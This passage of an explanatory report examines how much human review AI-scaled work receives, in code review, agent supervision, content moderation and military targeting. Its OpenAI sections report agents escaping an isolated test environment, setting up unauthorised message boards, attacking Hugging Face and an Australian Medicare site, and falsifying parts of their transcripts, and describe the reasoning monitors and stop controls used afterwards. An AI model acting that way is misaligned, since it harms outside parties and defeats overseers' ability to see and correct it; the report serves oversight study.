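| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests on which a human reviewer commented | about 39% | about 21% |
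| Pull requests that a person approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |

These percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests roughly tripled. The share without any human review rose from 11% to 32%, so the number of such pull requests rose roughly ninefold.

Reviewers did not do less work, even though the share of pull requests with a human comment fell by almost half. The number with a comment rose by about two thirds, only slightly more than the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers would probably have found more to comment on if they had read the extra code as carefully as before, although some of these approvals may have followed a careful reading that found nothing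 wrong.

The company would have needed about twice as many reviewers as it had in April 2026 to return to the old number of pull requests per reviewer. Each reviewer would still have had more to review than before, because the pull requests had become larger.

Code also spent longer in the queue. He and colleagues measured the time from the first saved change to the final decision. The threshold for the slowest tenth of pull requests rose to about 66 hours during 2025, then fell in early 2026 because more pull requests received no human comment, not because reviewers became faster. For pull requests that did receive a human comment, the threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the increase.

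After adjusting for size, pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to a decision than others by the same author in the same month. This is elapsed time, and reviewers may have spent most of it on other things. The company's logs do not record how long they worked on each review.

### Whether less human review let more faults through

The company's records show no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were more likely to open a bug fix in the week after completing an AI-written pull request, but their likelihood of adding a new feature rose by about the same amount. They seem to have been busier in general, not just with repairs.

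This is reassuring about obvious faults, but a security hole or a design that is hard to maintain can go unnoticed for much longer than a week. The researchers had no access to the company's issue tracker or incident records. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests overall, but the researchers could not tell from the data whether developers were clearing old bugs or fixing new ones in AI-written code. The company also controlled how the label for AI-written code was applied, so safer changes may have been more likely to receive it.

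The study also covers only one company, with unlimited AI budgets and many new code repositories. He and colleagues treat its productivity gains as an upper limit for the industry. They recommend that companies set targets for how much code people review and how thoroughly, and decide in advance which pull requests can go ahead without human review.

That advice fits the evidence from the Swedish breast screening trial, in which a human still read every mammogram and researchers counted the cancers that screening missed. The software company let about a third of its changes skip human review, without a comparable follow-up.

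### Code review elsewhere

Public code shows a similar shift. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-generated and human-written pull requests in the same projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Most of the AI-generated pull requests received no review, and AI agents dominated the reviews of the rest. When people took part, they were often instructing an agent rather than assessing the code independently. A company that counts every human comment as a review could therefore overestimate how much checking takes place.

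Whether code gets reviewed may depend more on how many agents a person runs than on whether they use AI at all. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source projects in AI research and development, and counted a pull request as reviewed if someone other than its author had formally reviewed it. The rate stayed at about 80% for code with no detected AI use. It was typically about 8 percentage points lower for AI-assisted code, but this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people caused it. For people running fleets of agents, the rate fell below 30%.

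Researchers disagree about whether AI-written code needs more rounds of review than human-written code. Zhong and colleagues analysed 278,790 review conversations and found 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code, according to *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026). A study by He and colleagues found no difference at their company. Both results could be right, because a company's own engineers know its code and can test a change before submitting it, while an outside contributor to a public project may not.

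Firms that sell tools to software teams have larger samples but less detailed methods. DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* reports that the median pull request among the same group of companies grew from 44 to 72 lines between July 2025 and June 2026, an increase of 64%. He and colleagues found similar growth, so larger pull requests are probably common.

The evidence on speed seems to conflict. Kodus' *State of AI Code Review 2026* (2026) reports that the time to complete a pull request fell from 18.9 hours to 1.7 hours. Kodus attributes the fall to new teams that work in small, fast steps, not to changes in existing teams. Faster completion is also weak evidence of faster review, because a company can complete pull requests sooner by skipping review.

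### How people supervise AI agents

Programmers can also check an agent's work as it goes. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people supervise Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By default, Claude Code asks for permission before each action, but users can let it take every action without asking and interrupt it when they want to change course.

People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of them, while those with about 750 sessions used it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used the tool around ten times. A turn runs from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

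Experienced users have therefore moved from output review towards continuous monitoring. Anthropic considers this a reasonable strategy and argues against rules that would require people to approve every action. The programmer and writer Willison also doubts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps leads to safe behaviour. They are probably right that constant approval works badly, since Turan's simulated reviewer missed more when it had to check everything. But people who monitor continuously become less attentive over time (the vigilance decrement), and Anthropic has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions. Its data do not show which arrangement prevents more harm.

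Users most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or corrections, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users also stopped it because they had enough help already, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their requirements. These are mostly ordinary ways of managing work, so the interruption rate is a poor measure of how often people catch dangerous behaviour.

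The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand lasted more than about 25 minutes in autumn 2025 and more than 45 minutes by early January 2026. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. These figures end in early 2026, and agents can now work alone for much longer.

Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. The AI model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the true rates are probably lower. People are least involved in the tasks where an error may be hardest to spot, partly because approving every step takes longer when there are more steps.

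Only 0.8% of the actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible. If a company could identify these reliably, it could ask a person to approve about one action in 125 and let the others go ahead. A long series of reversible actions can still do damage if nobody notices in time to reverse them.

It is unclear how much staff time this supervision takes. According to a later study by Anthropic, Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, but that includes giving instructions and reading results, and nobody has measured how much of it is spent on oversight.

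### Logs, search tools and stop controls

A person who approves every action an AI agent takes sees each one as it happens. Once people stop approving every action, they depend on records and tools to find out what the agent did.

An AI agent's log has to show what the agent did, when, for which task and with whose permission, and which actions belong to the same piece of work. Anthropic can follow a whole session in its own product, but it can't reliably tell which requests from a customer's software belong together. Someone reading a log without these links might see one entry for opening a file and another for sending a message, and not know that the same agent did both. Customers can build the links into their own systems, but someone has to design and maintain them.

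The organisation also needs secure storage for the log, tools to search and summarise it, and someone on duty who can stop the agents. In July 2026, an incident at the AI company OpenAI tested all three at once.

### How long OpenAI took to notice its agents

During an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents broke out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) shows that there were many chances to stop them.

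An agent left its first unauthorised message for other agents on 12 May, during training. In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent using a message board and others reaching the internet without permission. On 4 July, the agents' activity caused an outage in an internal system, and the security team opened an incident the next day. The team rebuilt the system and the tests resumed. The people leading the response did not realise the agents were communicating, and within days the agents set up a new message board. The agents attacked Hugging Face between 10 and 13 July.

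A security alert on 19 July led to a wider investigation, and the next day investigators connected the agents to the Hugging Face attack, nearly eight weeks after the first team's observations. Some OpenAI staff had already seen the warning signs, but the company lacked a reliable way to get that information to the people who could act on it. More people watching the agents might also have helped.

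OpenAI also had automated monitors that checked agents' written reasoning for misbehaviour. They covered most of its internal coding agents and many training runs, but not these tests. OpenAI reports that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI made the assessment after it knew what to look for.

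Since the incident, OpenAI has required monitoring for all training and tests in which sufficiently capable models use tools. Serious alerts now page researchers and security engineers. For the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI has also clarified who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

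This is a sensible default, because an uncertain overseer stops the agents instead of letting them continue. It also requires someone to be available at all hours. Keeping one researcher and one security engineer on duty around the clock would take 11 employees at the coverage factor of 5.25, though an on-call rota could need fewer. A large group of agents can also do a lot in half an hour. The agents in this incident sent an average of about 290 messages and files every half hour for five days. OpenAI eventually wants software to shut down the most serious cases without waiting for a person.

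### Reconstructing what 1,200 agents did

After the incident, OpenAI let outside researchers examine the records. METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an unusually complete account of the work involved.

| Resource or record | Amount |
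|---|---|
| Investigators | 3 |
| Time at OpenAI's offices | 6 days, over three visits |
| OpenAI researchers interviewed in some depth | 9 |
| Cost of AI used for the analysis | about $400,000 |
| Agents that used the message board | about 1,200 |
| Message board entries | about 1.2 million |
| Distinct messages and files in those entries | more than 70,000 |
| Transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning | about 1,300 |
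| Analysis written by AI agents | well over 1,000 pages |

The on-site work took about 18 person-days, which is very little for an incident of this size. This was possible only because AI did most of the reading. METR describes most transcripts as very long, often many millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that AI models process). If they averaged one million tokens each, the 1,300 transcripts would contain roughly a billion words in total. One person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65,000 hours to read them, or 38 years at the 1,707 working hours a year used in the jail staffing example.

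Storing that much text is cheap by comparison. A billion words take up about five or six gigabytes, less than many phones can hold. The AI analysis cost about $300 per transcript. An organisation that budgets for keeping logs but not for reading them will have little idea of what is in them. Storage can still become expensive if a company records everything its agents do, including the great majority of runs in which nothing goes wrong.

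The transcripts also lacked timestamps for individual actions and gave only approximate start and end times. OpenAI told the investigators that recovering the timestamps was not feasible within the time and computing available, so METR had to estimate them. It checked its method against 20 exact times. Recording the time of each action as it happened would have avoided this work.

METR estimates that its transcripts captured slightly more than 90% of the agents' message board activity. Agents had falsified parts of over 7% of the transcripts, although every case the investigators found was a small experiment and easy to spot. The falsification is a strong reason to keep a separate copy of the log that agents cannot access.

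Using AI to read the records created another oversight problem. The analysis agents missed a large amount of data in one early chart and reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying, which could make bad behaviour look more innocent. The investigators tried to check this work, but the reports were long and hard to understand. METR believes a competent human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. It is therefore less confident in its findings than it would be for a simpler incident.

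The conclusions also depended on how much data OpenAI provided. On the first two visits, METR worked with about 285 transcripts. After METR pointed out what was missing, OpenAI supplied a much larger set for the third visit, and METR revised its report substantially. Even then, the investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. METR has acknowledged that a full investigation covering such questions could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

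### The delay in reporting the Medicare breach

OpenAI searched older records and found another incident, in which an agent researching medical spending had broken into a statistics website run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent obtained no personal information. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

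The breach happened on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after a review that covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company notified the Australian government on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. OpenAI said it spent the roughly four weeks between documenting the breach and notifying the government "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

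The message was then delayed again at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. OpenAI had emailed it to an address where members of the public report security problems. Staff checked that inbox once a day and found the email almost 36 hours later, on a Friday afternoon. They began to verify the problem on Monday and confirmed it on Tuesday. The prime minister's office did not hear about the breach until nine days after the email.

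The email did not go to Services Australia's security centre, which operates around the clock. A company that deploys agents could keep a current list of emergency contacts, which would cost almost nothing and could save days. AP's *OpenAI’s breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised both the delay and the use of a generic address. His government is also investigating why its own security agencies had not detected the breach.

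### Social media companies are replacing moderators with AI

Social media companies have years of experience reviewing more content than any workforce could check in full. Software removes most of the posts that break the rules, and human moderators handle difficult cases, appeals and mistakes. Several companies are now cutting their teams of moderators.

TikTok announced cuts to its Irish trust and safety staff on 1 July 2026, but reports differ on their size. infoLibre's *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa*, a translation of reporting by the French outlet Mediapart, gives 667 jobs, or 40% of TikTok's workforce in Ireland. Capital's *TikTok a anunțat concedieri masive în echipele de moderare* gives about 300. *Moderarea postărilor pe TikTok se schimbă radical* (Moise, 2026) reports that TikTok also plans to create hundreds of specialist jobs in Dublin, so the lower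 figure may already subtract some of these new jobs. TikTok had already cut moderation teams in London, the Netherlands and Germany in 2025.

TikTok sends posts to moderators by language rather than by region, so job losses in Dublin can affect users in other countries. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to report how many moderators they have for each official EU language, because a platform with many moderators overall can have hardly any for some languages. Keeping one moderator on duty at all hours for each of the 24 languages takes 126 employees at the coverage factor of 5.25. A company with fewer posts still needs that many to avoid leaving some languages uncovered at night, unless its moderators work in several languages.

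TikTok says automated systems detected and removed 97% of the content it took down between January and April 2026. This figure doesn't measure the software's accuracy, because it leaves out harmful posts that stayed up and includes wrongful removals. Capital reports that moderators told *The Independent* the software mistook hand gestures for guns and stains on walls for blood, and missed coded combinations of emojis.

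Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, introduced more advanced AI moderation in March 2026. Employees told *The Guardian* that layoffs had cut some moderation teams by half or two thirds and that the AI made mistakes with nuance, especially outside English (*Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences*, 2026). HuffPost Greece's *Meta* reports that one employee tried several times to raise a problem with a particular team before finding out that it no longer existed. Losing such a team removes both reviewers and a route for escalating problems.

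Meta replied that in its tests, the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and caught 10% more violations. If the tests were fair, that is an improvement, but results can still be worse in smaller languages. If English accounted for 80% of decisions and people were equally accurate in every language, the AI could make 25% fewer mistakes than people in English and 35% more in all other languages, and still make 13% fewer overall. Error rates for each language would show whether the employees' complaint is justified.

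The number of wrongful removals is also uncertain. The monitoring group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. The group may have received more reports as it became better known, and some of the accounts may have broken the rules.

### Moderators' turnover and health

The layoffs at Covalen, Meta's main moderation contractor in Ireland, give a rough indication of how long moderators stay. In spring 2026 the company announced that it would dismiss 720 people, about 400 of whom had worked there for less than two years, according to infoLibre. High turnover could explain this, but so could recent hiring or a decision to dismiss newer staff first. Many of the dismissed workers must wait six months before they can work for another Meta contractor, so Meta could struggle to rehire experienced moderators quickly if the AI performed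 badly.

HuffPost Greece reports that former moderators for a Meta contractor in Kenya, paid as little as $1.50 an hour, have described post-traumatic stress disorder and other serious mental health problems after reviewing graphic material. These accounts come from people who took legal action, so they do not show how common such harm is among moderators. But they are a good reason to include psychological support and time away from the screen in the cost of review. Automation could reduce the number of disturbing posts people have to see. But if the software handles the easy cases and passes on the worst, disturbing posts could make up a larger share of what the remaining moderators review.

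## Military targeting in the 2026 Iran war and earlier campaigns

When armed forces use AI to propose targets, reviewers have to catch mistakes before the weapon hits, because a strike, unlike the removal of a social media post, cannot be reversed. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets with the help of AI. One was a primary school in the city of Minab. Over the previous year, the Pentagon had cut most of the staff who specialised in preventing civilian deaths.

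### The people between a proposed target and a strike

The main US targeting software is the Maven Smart System, made by Palantir. It combines satellite images, radar, intelligence reports and other data, suggests targets, and helps staff rank them and choose weapons. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Maven also uses language models such as Anthropic's Claude to summarise documents. People then take each target through several steps.

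| Step | Main question | Staff needed |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst check | Is the site what the record says, and is the record still right? | Intelligence analysts and imagery specialists |
| Collateral-damage estimate | How many civilians could the strike harm, and would another weapon or time of day reduce that? | Specialists who match weapons to targets, sometimes with civilian-harm specialists |
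| Legal review | Is the target lawful, and would the expected civilian harm be excessive? | Military lawyers |
| Approval | Should the strike go ahead? | A commander with the necessary authority |
| Later assessment | What did the strike hit, and whom did it harm? | Imagery analysts, investigators and staff who receive outside reports |

The later steps rely heavily on the analyst's check. If the record describes a school as a naval building, the damage estimate will probably leave out the children, and a lawyer will review the strike as an attack on a military site. Extra lawyers would do little to correct such an error unless they had time to question the record.

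Commanders are legally responsible for strikes, whatever software they use. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires weapon systems to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but Lyngaas's *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* says it leaves the meaning of "appropriate" open. Like the EU's AI Act, the directive sets no number of reviewers or minimum time per decision.

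Two decisions by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth affected the later steps. According to the Daily Herald, he let commanders approve strikes without higher-level authorisation, which saves time but removes a second review. The Intercept (2026) reports that he also fired the military's top lawyers. This could make the remaining lawyers less willing to object, even if it does not reduce the number who review targets.

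### Earlier evidence on how many people targeting takes

The best-known claim about Maven's effect on staffing comes from exercises by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Probasco (2024) reported in *Building the Tech Coalition* that about 20 people using Maven could match the performance of the targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 people.

The claim is plausible for finding targets and assigning weapons to them, since much of that work used to involve copying information between programs. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, says Maven replaced eight or nine separate systems. But an exercise is a poor test of whether 20 people would notice that a military building had become a school. The figure may also exclude analysts elsewhere who build and update the target records. If it means 20 people on duty at all hours, the unit would need 105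 employees, using the coverage factor of 5.25.

Abraham (2024) reported in the Israeli magazine *+972* that Israeli intelligence officers spent about 20 seconds checking each person in Gaza whom a system called Lavender had marked as a suspected militant. They mainly confirmed that the target was a man, although they knew that the system was wrong about one time in ten. The officers spoke anonymously, and the Israeli military disputed the account, saying that its analysts had to examine each target independently.

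At its peak, Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people, according to the same report. Checking each of them for 20 seconds would take about 206 hours in total. Checking each for half an hour would take 18,500 hours, or about a year's work for 11 people. An army could easily afford that many analysts, so if the reports are accurate, the checks were probably short more because of the pace commanders wanted than because of a shortage of money.

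Years of demand for trained drone crews left US Air Force pilots with heavy workloads and too little time for training. A 2014 audit by the US Government Accountability Office found that the Air Force had set its planned number of drone pilots per unit in 2008 without counting all their tasks. The Air Force then operated with fewer pilots than planned and had no minimum staffing level below which it would stop adding missions.

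A drone such as the Reaper needs a pilot and a sensor operator, so keeping one drone in the air around the clock takes about 11 people at the same coverage factor, not counting the crews who launch and land it or the analysts who watch its video. Analysts can learn who uses a building by watching hours of video, so a shortage of crews can also weaken the analyst check.

### The pace of the Iran campaign

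US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026). That averages one target every 86 seconds on the first day and one every four minutes over the whole period. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, said AI had helped cut processes from hours or days to seconds. His predecessor, General Erik Kurilla, said the command had built a system that could strike more than 1,000 targets every 24 hours, with capacity for more.

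These rates do not show how long reviewers spent on each target. The military can choose a fixed site years before it attacks, and Albergotti reports that the compound in Minab was probably on a list that US staff had compiled over decades. Military experts told Albergotti that human reviewers would normally confirm such targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike.

That final check could be a bottleneck. Spending half an hour on each of 1,000 targets would take 500 analyst-hours. Finishing in 48 hours would require 11 analysts on duty at all times, and finishing in 24 would require 21, or about 42 people on 12-hour shifts. A large command could probably find that many analysts, but only if it planned for the surge and kept them off other work.

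It is unclear how thorough the check was in this case. The fullest public account is a Bloomberg investigation based on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials. NDTV's summary of it, *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, reports that the administration's order for an overwhelming assault shortened the time for finalising targets. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, staff had previously taken hours to prepare proposed target lists, and Maven cut much of that work to minutes.

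Faster software gives analysts more time to question each record only if commanders use the hours it saves for that purpose. In this campaign, they seem to have used many of those hours to strike more targets. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that rushing is harder to justify when a government plans strikes in a war it chose to start than when it responds to an attack.

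### How the Pentagon cut its civilian-harm staff

In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm, after years of heavy civilian casualties in Iraq, Afghanistan and elsewhere. Specialists working under the plan map where civilians live and work and suggest ways to attack that are less dangerous to them. ProPublica reports that the Pentagon intended to embed the specialists in targeting teams. Some also acted as a "red team" that argued against proposed strikes.

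The programme had staffing problems before anyone cut it. The Department of Defense Inspector General (2026) found that 15 parts of the department struggled to hire qualified people. By February 2025, the department had mostly completed seven of the plan's 11 objectives and partly completed the other four. Officials then proposed major changes, and the department lost or reassigned many of the specialists, although Hegseth had announced no decision. It also stopped funding a shared data system due to start on 1 October 2025. By the end of September 2025, when the plan should have been complete, the department had fully met none of the objectives.

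Published counts of the remaining staff differ:

| Group | Before the cuts | At the start of the Iran war | Origin of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central Command's team | 10 | 1 | Question from Senator Mark Kelly, confirmed by Cooper |
| Central Command's team | 16 | 1 | ProPublica |
| Whole department | Just under 200 | About 24, some part-time | ProPublica |
| Whole department | Not stated | Fewer than 20, after a cut of about 90% | Bloomberg |

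The larger figure for Central Command may include vacant posts or part-time staff. The command said it needed at least nine people to function, according to ProPublica's reporting, republished by Defense One as *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026). In an early 2025 memo, the command warned that cuts would lead to "an increased risk of target misidentification". This warning is stronger evidence than criticism made after the Minab strike because hindsight could not have influenced it.

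Cooper defended the command's arrangements at a Senate hearing in May 2026. According to the transcript from Senator Mark Kelly's office (*In SASC Hearing, Kelly Demands Answers on Cuts to Civilian Protection Staff*), Cooper said the nine people removed from the team had moved into other roles, where they continued to work on safeguards. He also said "dozens, if not hundreds" of people were involved in preventing civilian harm, and that this work had become part of the command's culture.

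This is a fair objection to counting the one remaining specialist as the only remaining reviewer. Analysts, lawyers and weapons specialists all have a duty to look for civilians, and nine experienced people could spread good habits among them. But Cooper did not say what the nine now do, and when hundreds of people share a task, it can happen that none of them takes responsibility for it. The command has not said how many people have the time and authority to object to a target, which would be the useful figure.

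By a rough calculation, a dedicated team of ten, each working the 1,707 hours a year used in the jail staffing example, could spend 79 minutes a year on each of 13,000 targets, compared with eight minutes for one person. The team would help less in a last-minute rush, because ten people working 12-hour days for two days would have only 14 minutes for each of the first 1,000 targets. It would therefore have been most useful for checking records in the months before the war.

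The Pentagon may reverse some of the cuts. In April 2026, its policy chief, Elbridge Colby, proposed a programme with 70 full-time staff, about 35% of the original number. In a letter published by Senator Luján's office (2026), senators cited reports that Central Command's own team had shrunk to one person before receiving extra staff for the war. If so, the command found it needed more people, but staff who arrive after a campaign begins cannot check its first targets.

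### The strike on the school in Minab

Two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh school on the morning of 28 February, according to Bloomberg, although some accounts describe three strikes. Airwars (2026), a British group that tracks civilian harm, has identified at least 157 dead by name, including 123 children. Minab's prosecutor gave a final toll of 156 in April, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers, and withdrew an earlier figure of 168. Iranian officials have given a toll of 175, according to a New York Times article republished by the Miami Herald as *A Top U.S. Commander Dismisses Reports of Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026). Airwars' figure is probably the most reliable, because its researchers checked the names against independent sources.

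The school stood on land that had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) puts it less than 100 yards from the naval installation. A wall had separated the two since 2015, and the school had its own entrances by early 2016, according to a Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Bloomberg's investigation found that the walls and entrances were complete by 2017, and that a 2018 satellite image showed a football pitch and children's play markings. Any of these dates would have given the US military at least eight years to correct its record.

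The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible and that outdated targeting data might be the cause. Central Command has not publicly accepted responsibility. According to the Washington Examiner's *Iran school allegedly hit by US was on active missile site*, Cooper told a congressional committee in May that the incident "correlated" with a US strike and described the site as an active Revolutionary Guards base.

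### Three explanations for the error

The best-supported explanation is that the main intelligence database still listed the site as a military facility and nobody corrected it. Officials cited by Bloomberg said some US analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the database used for targeting. The analysts had done part of the checking properly, but the organisation had no reliable way to get their finding to the people choosing targets. OpenAI had a similar problem before its agents attacked Hugging Face.

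The New York Times reported in June that targeting staff had used seven-year-old satellite imagery that did not show the school. But imagery from 2019 should have shown the walls and the pitch, which were already visible in 2018. Perhaps the 2019 image was less clear, or staff looked at it without asking whether the building had changed use. Publishing the image and the date someone last opened it would help to settle this.

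Others blame the reduction in review capacity. Officials told Bloomberg that no civilian-harm specialist examined the Minab site before the strike, and that such a review could have reduced the risk but was not mandatory. A full team might therefore have spent its time on other targets. The cuts also cannot explain the database error, which was already years old when they began. They removed one chance to find the error, and nobody has estimated how likely a review would have been to find it.

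The third explanation is reliance on AI. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. Palantir told Bloomberg that others were responsible for the data and for spotting gaps in the intelligence, and that nothing showed a fault in its software. Both accounts can be true, because if analysts believed the software was checking the age of records, they had less reason to do so themselves, and nobody could end up checking even though the software worked as designed.

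Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) combines these explanations, arguing that AI carried existing errors into decisions at great speed and left fewer opportunities for verification. This fits the reported facts, but the effect of speed is still an inference, because a slow campaign that used the same database could also have hit the school.

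Earlier US strikes support that caution. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, cites a 2015 strike on an Afghan medical facility that killed at least 42 people and a 2021 strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians. Both happened before the civilian-harm programme existed, and neither was part of a campaign of 1,000 strikes a day. They show that disastrous mistakes can happen without the recent cuts or the pace of strikes in Iran, but not how much either increases the risk.

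Researchers cannot separate these effects in the Minab case either, because the Pentagon cut specialist staff, loosened approval rules, relied more heavily on Maven and began a much faster campaign, all within about a year. To estimate the effect of staffing, they would need to compare similar targets that did and did not receive a specialist's review. The US air campaign in Yemen in spring 2025, in which the Pentagon's annual report counts 153 civilians killed, is little help as a comparison because the staff cuts were already under way. The Minab case does show that formal human approval is a weak safeguard when every approver relies on the same outdated record.

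### Whether AI could have caught the mistake

Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because a closer look at satellite images or a simple internet search could have prevented it. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. Software could have checked the target's coordinates against such listings and public maps, and compared old satellite images with new ones. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want automatic checks like these, which would send anomalies to a person.

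Palantir's response to the strike gives this argument some support. The company has since added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the functions told Bloomberg they had already found some anomalies. That suggests the check was technically possible. But Palantir has not published how many of those anomalies were real errors, how many errors the software missed, or whether it would have flagged the Minab site as it appeared in February.

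The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* states that platforms like Palantir's already include functions that flag old data and prompt further verification. If so, the failure lay in how staff had configured the system. That account is hard to reconcile with Palantir adding a re-examination function afterwards, unless the older functions checked only the age of data and not its consistency. Either way, someone had to specify the check, switch it on and decide who would receive its warnings.

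Air Force Times reported 2024 Pentagon data, often cited against trusting AI in targeting, showing that Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and below 30% in bad conditions. The data are a good reason not to let software overrule an analyst's judgement, but only weak evidence against using automatic warnings that prompt the analyst to look again. The figures are old, and recognising an object in an image is a different task from noticing that a map lists a school at a target's address.

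Analysts would still have to investigate the warnings from an automatic check. If it flagged 5% of 13,000 targets and each warning took an analyst half an hour, the 650 warnings would take 325 hours, about a week's work for eight people. Spending half an hour on every target would take 6,500 hours. The command would need those eight people in place before the strikes, and they would need the authority to remove a target while they investigated it.

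The argument that AI could have caught the mistake is therefore persuasive if the AI is used as a separate check against independent sources. An AI system that read only the main database would have repeated the error. Connecting that database to the one containing the analysts' 2019 notes might have been enough without AI. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, says militaries rarely ask for AI features that prevent such harm. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Lewis also warns that AI that merely copies existing tasks can speed up mistakes based on unchecked assumptions.

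### Checking strikes afterwards, and what remains unpublished

Lewis considers assessing strikes afterwards the most important safeguard, because a military that does not examine its results cannot tell whether its tools are helping. This assessment also requires staff while analysts are busy with the next strikes. Pentagon policy requires an initial review of every reported civilian casualty, at least to establish whether US forces were active in the area.

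Central Command's record on civilian casualties is hard to assess. At the hearing on 14 May, Cooper said he knew of only one civilian casualty incident in more than 13,600 strikes. Airwars had recorded at least 300 incidents in Iran, though Israeli strikes may have caused some of them. Cooper conceded that his staff had not investigated the incidents that journalists and human rights groups had documented. Officials told The New York Times that some investigations had moved from the command to a small team at the Pentagon.

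The following week, Cooper told another committee that he and his staff had spent the weekend reviewing 39 incidents from a New York Times article. They concluded that only the Minab strike matched a US attack and that the other 38 did not involve US munitions. A weekend may have been enough for a first check of reported times and places against strike logs, but it is very little time to examine fragments, interview witnesses and test whether the logs are complete.

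The military's own investigation of Minab began in March, and officials say it has been almost complete for several months. Advisers to Hegseth planned to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon said the investigation was still under way. O'Connor reported on 26 November that the findings had still not been released. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would force the Pentagon to hand over the report, but the House version would require it to give the report to only one committee.

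A UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime and said the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, according to NDTV. The White House dismissed the body that received the mission's report. The finding concerns legal responsibility and does not establish how many people reviewed the target or what Maven showed them.

The role of language models is also unclear. Amnesty International USA notes that Anthropic's chief executive does not know whether or how the company's software helped to select targets in Iran. The senators asked in their letter whether anyone had used AI to identify, prioritise or recommend the Minab site, and whether civilian-harm specialists had taken part in planning the war. Access logs could show who opened the site's record in the last 48 hours and how long they spent on it, which matters just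 as much for staffing.

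## Investigations of automated decisions in benefits and insurance

An Australian royal commission, leaks and freedom-of-information lawsuits have given investigators of benefits and insurance systems better access to internal records than journalists had in the Minab case. These investigators found organisations that made more decisions against people while giving staff less time to check those decisions. In the most recent case, a US Medicare programme began using AI in January 2026 to screen requests for treatment.

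### Michigan and Australia cut the checks

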